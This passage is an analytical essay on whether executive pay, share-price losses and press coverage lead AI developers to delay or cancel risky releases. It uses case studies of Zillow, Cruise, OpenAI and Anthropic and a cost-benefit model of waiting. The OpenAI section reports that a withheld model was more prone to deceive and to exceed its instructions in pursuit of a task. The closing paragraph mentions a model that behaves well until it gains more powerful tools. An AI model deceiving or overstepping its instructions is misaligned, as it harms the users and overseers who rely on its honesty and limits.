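### Option pay and recalls

A chief executive's pay can encourage risk before anything has gone wrong. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) summarizes research by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak on 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers measured the share of each executive's pay that came as stock options over two years, then counted the company's product recalls in the following year. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall.

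Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a press report that raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. For example, a 10% chance of a recall would rise to 13.5%.

These companies faced similar regulation, so differences between regulators are unlikely to explain the result, but the boards' preferences might. A board that wants products on the market quickly may both pay its chief executive in options and approve shorter tests. If so, replacing the options would do little unless the board also became more patient. Kamiya and colleagues found that boards moved from options to restricted shares after data breaches, but those boards may have changed their attitude to risk at the same time.

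Options had almost no effect on chief executives who had founded their companies. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, suggests that founders are more cautious because they usually own many shares and feel that their reputations depend on the company. This is mildly reassuring about founder-run developers such as Meta and Anthropic. But the study covered food, consumer goods and medical companies, where founders may have had less reason to fear that a rival would release a product first.

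### What the press reports after AI incidents

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, collected 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents and used language models to extract the responses described in one news article for each. They were able to classify 6,893 entries. An existing list of AI safety measures from MIT did not cover many of the responses, so they added four categories:

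- corrective and restrictive actions
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions
- financial, economic and market controls
- avoidance and denial.

The new categories made up 37% of the responses in two of the databases and 42% in the third. Some of these responses came from regulators, courts and others rather than from the company at fault.

The results don't show whether companies became more careful. Popchanovska and colleagues did not check whether companies carried out the measures or whether the measures worked, and some were only promises or advice to users. Journalists are also more likely to report a lawsuit or a denial than a change in how a company tests its models.

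A better test would be whether a company had fewer similar incidents afterwards, relative to how much people used its products. If a chatbot's users double and its incidents stay at 20 a year, the rate per user has halved. Kalaignanam and colleagues could adjust for this because they knew how many cars each brand had sold, but incident databases don't record how often people use each AI system.

### Four AI companies that stopped or waited

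Individual cases show more clearly what companies were responding to.

| Company and action | Listed when it acted? | Most visible pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow closed its home-buying business, November 2021 | Yes | Losses on houses it had overpaid for |
| Cruise recalled 950 robotaxis, November 2023 | Only its parent, General Motors | Suspension of its permits |
| OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No | Poor results in alignment tests |
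| Anthropic delayed training its next model, November 2026 | Yes, for less than two weeks | No incident, according to its chief executive |

Zillow used an algorithm to estimate what houses would sell for, then bought them to resell at a profit, but it paid too much for many of them. In October 2021 it stopped making new offers, and on 2 November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its shares fell by about 25% the next day. The shares had already fallen when Zillow stopped making offers, but most of the loss came after the decision to close and so can't have caused it.

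Zillow had a strong motive to act even without pressure from investors because, unlike most firms with safety failures, it bore most of the harm itself. People who sold homes to it at inflated prices gained from the mistake.

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days after California suspended its permits. In November it recalled its robotaxis to update the software that had made one of them drag a pedestrian, and its chief executive resigned. The share price probably mattered little, since shares in General Motors, Cruise's owner, had fallen only about 2% after the suspension.

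General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need. The accident made the business slower and more expensive to build, so it probably contributed to the decision. GM ended the danger from Cruise's cars by closing the business rather than making the cars safer, and competitors continued to run theirs.

OpenAI had no share price to protect when it paused parts of its work on the model GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns. The pause was short, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the model's release on 3 September.

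OpenAI gave up more with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) explains that the model did badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

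Investors could still have influenced the decision, since OpenAI was raising money that month and planned to list its shares later. They could have pushed either way, because a failure would have alarmed them, but withholding the model might have too. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Customers would have noticed this safety problem as a flaw in the product.

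Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A developer that cancels one release can choose differently next time, when it may be further behind its rivals or have less cash.

Anthropic's is the only one of the four delays that a listed developer announced before a specific failure or bad test result. Dario Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November 2026, that the company would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

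Anthropic's public shareholders could not have blocked the delay, because the founders and the trust control the votes. Of the two companies in the table that held back a model over safety, one had no listed shares and the other's leaders can outvote its public shareholders. That suggests developers can be cautious without pressure from share prices. It doesn't show that listed companies are less careful, because journalists would have nothing to report if a company quietly dropped a dangerous model.

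### When waiting pays

Whether penalties are large enough depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a $2 trillion developer is about to release a model that should bring in $12 billion of extra profit in the year before another model replaces it. Delaying the release by a month costs $1 billion if the replacement still arrives on schedule. If rivals also use that month to win customers worth $2 billion, the delay costs $3 billion.

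The earlier estimate of the penalty for a public AI failure was $6 billion to $60 billion at a company this size. The low figure, 0.3% of the company's value, is also close to the average loss that Richardson and colleagues found after data breaches. A developer guided by profit waits only if

fall in chance of failure > cost of waiting ÷ (penalty × share of failures that become public).

The table shows how many percentage points the month of extra testing must take off the chance of a serious failure.

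| Penalty per public failure | Failures that become public | Waiting costs $1 billion | Waiting costs $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | All | 17 points | 50 points |
| $6 billion | One in ten | Never pays | Never pays |
| $60 billion | All | 1.7 points | 5 points |
| $60 billion | One in ten | 17 points | 50 points |

Testing can at most eliminate the original chance of failure. Suppose a month of testing would cut a model's chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%. With the low penalty, the developer should release the model immediately. With the high penalty, if every failure becomes public, the developer should wait if delay costs $1 billion but would only break even by waiting if delay costs $3 billion. If most failures stay hidden, it should not wait at either cost, even with the high penalty.

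The low penalty is more realistic for a company this size, and it may be too high. In Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's study, large companies lost only 0.06% of their value when widely read outlets reported a cyberattack. For this company, a loss of 0.06% would be $1.2 billion, and waiting would have to cut the chance of failure by at least 83 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Waiting might still be better for society. If the failure would do $100 billion of harm to other people, reducing its probability by 5 percentage points would save them $5 billion on average, which is more than the delay costs in either case.

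Cheaper precautions are easily worth their cost. If the penalty is $6 billion, the $40 million precaution from the earlier example pays for itself even if only one failure in five becomes public. Share prices can therefore give large developers a reason to pay for better tests, filters and monitoring, but usually not to postpone an important release.

The result could differ for a company that sells little besides AI. If a developer worth $1.5 trillion lost 11% of its market value, as CrowdStrike did on the first trading day after its outage, the loss would be $165 billion. A delay costing $1 billion would then be worth it if it cut the chance of such a failure by about 0.6 percentage points. But managers who expect the shares to recover within months, as CrowdStrike's did, would count much less than the full $165 billion as a loss.

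A developer can also reduce the cost of waiting by releasing the model to a few customers first. If a month of limited release costs $200 million instead of $1 billion, even the $6 billion penalty is enough to justify a limited release that cuts the chance of failure by more than 3.3 percentage points, provided every failure becomes public. Limited release works well for faults that a few thousand users would find within a month. It is much less useful for a fault that appears once in ten million answers, or for a model that behaves well until it gets access to more powerful tools.
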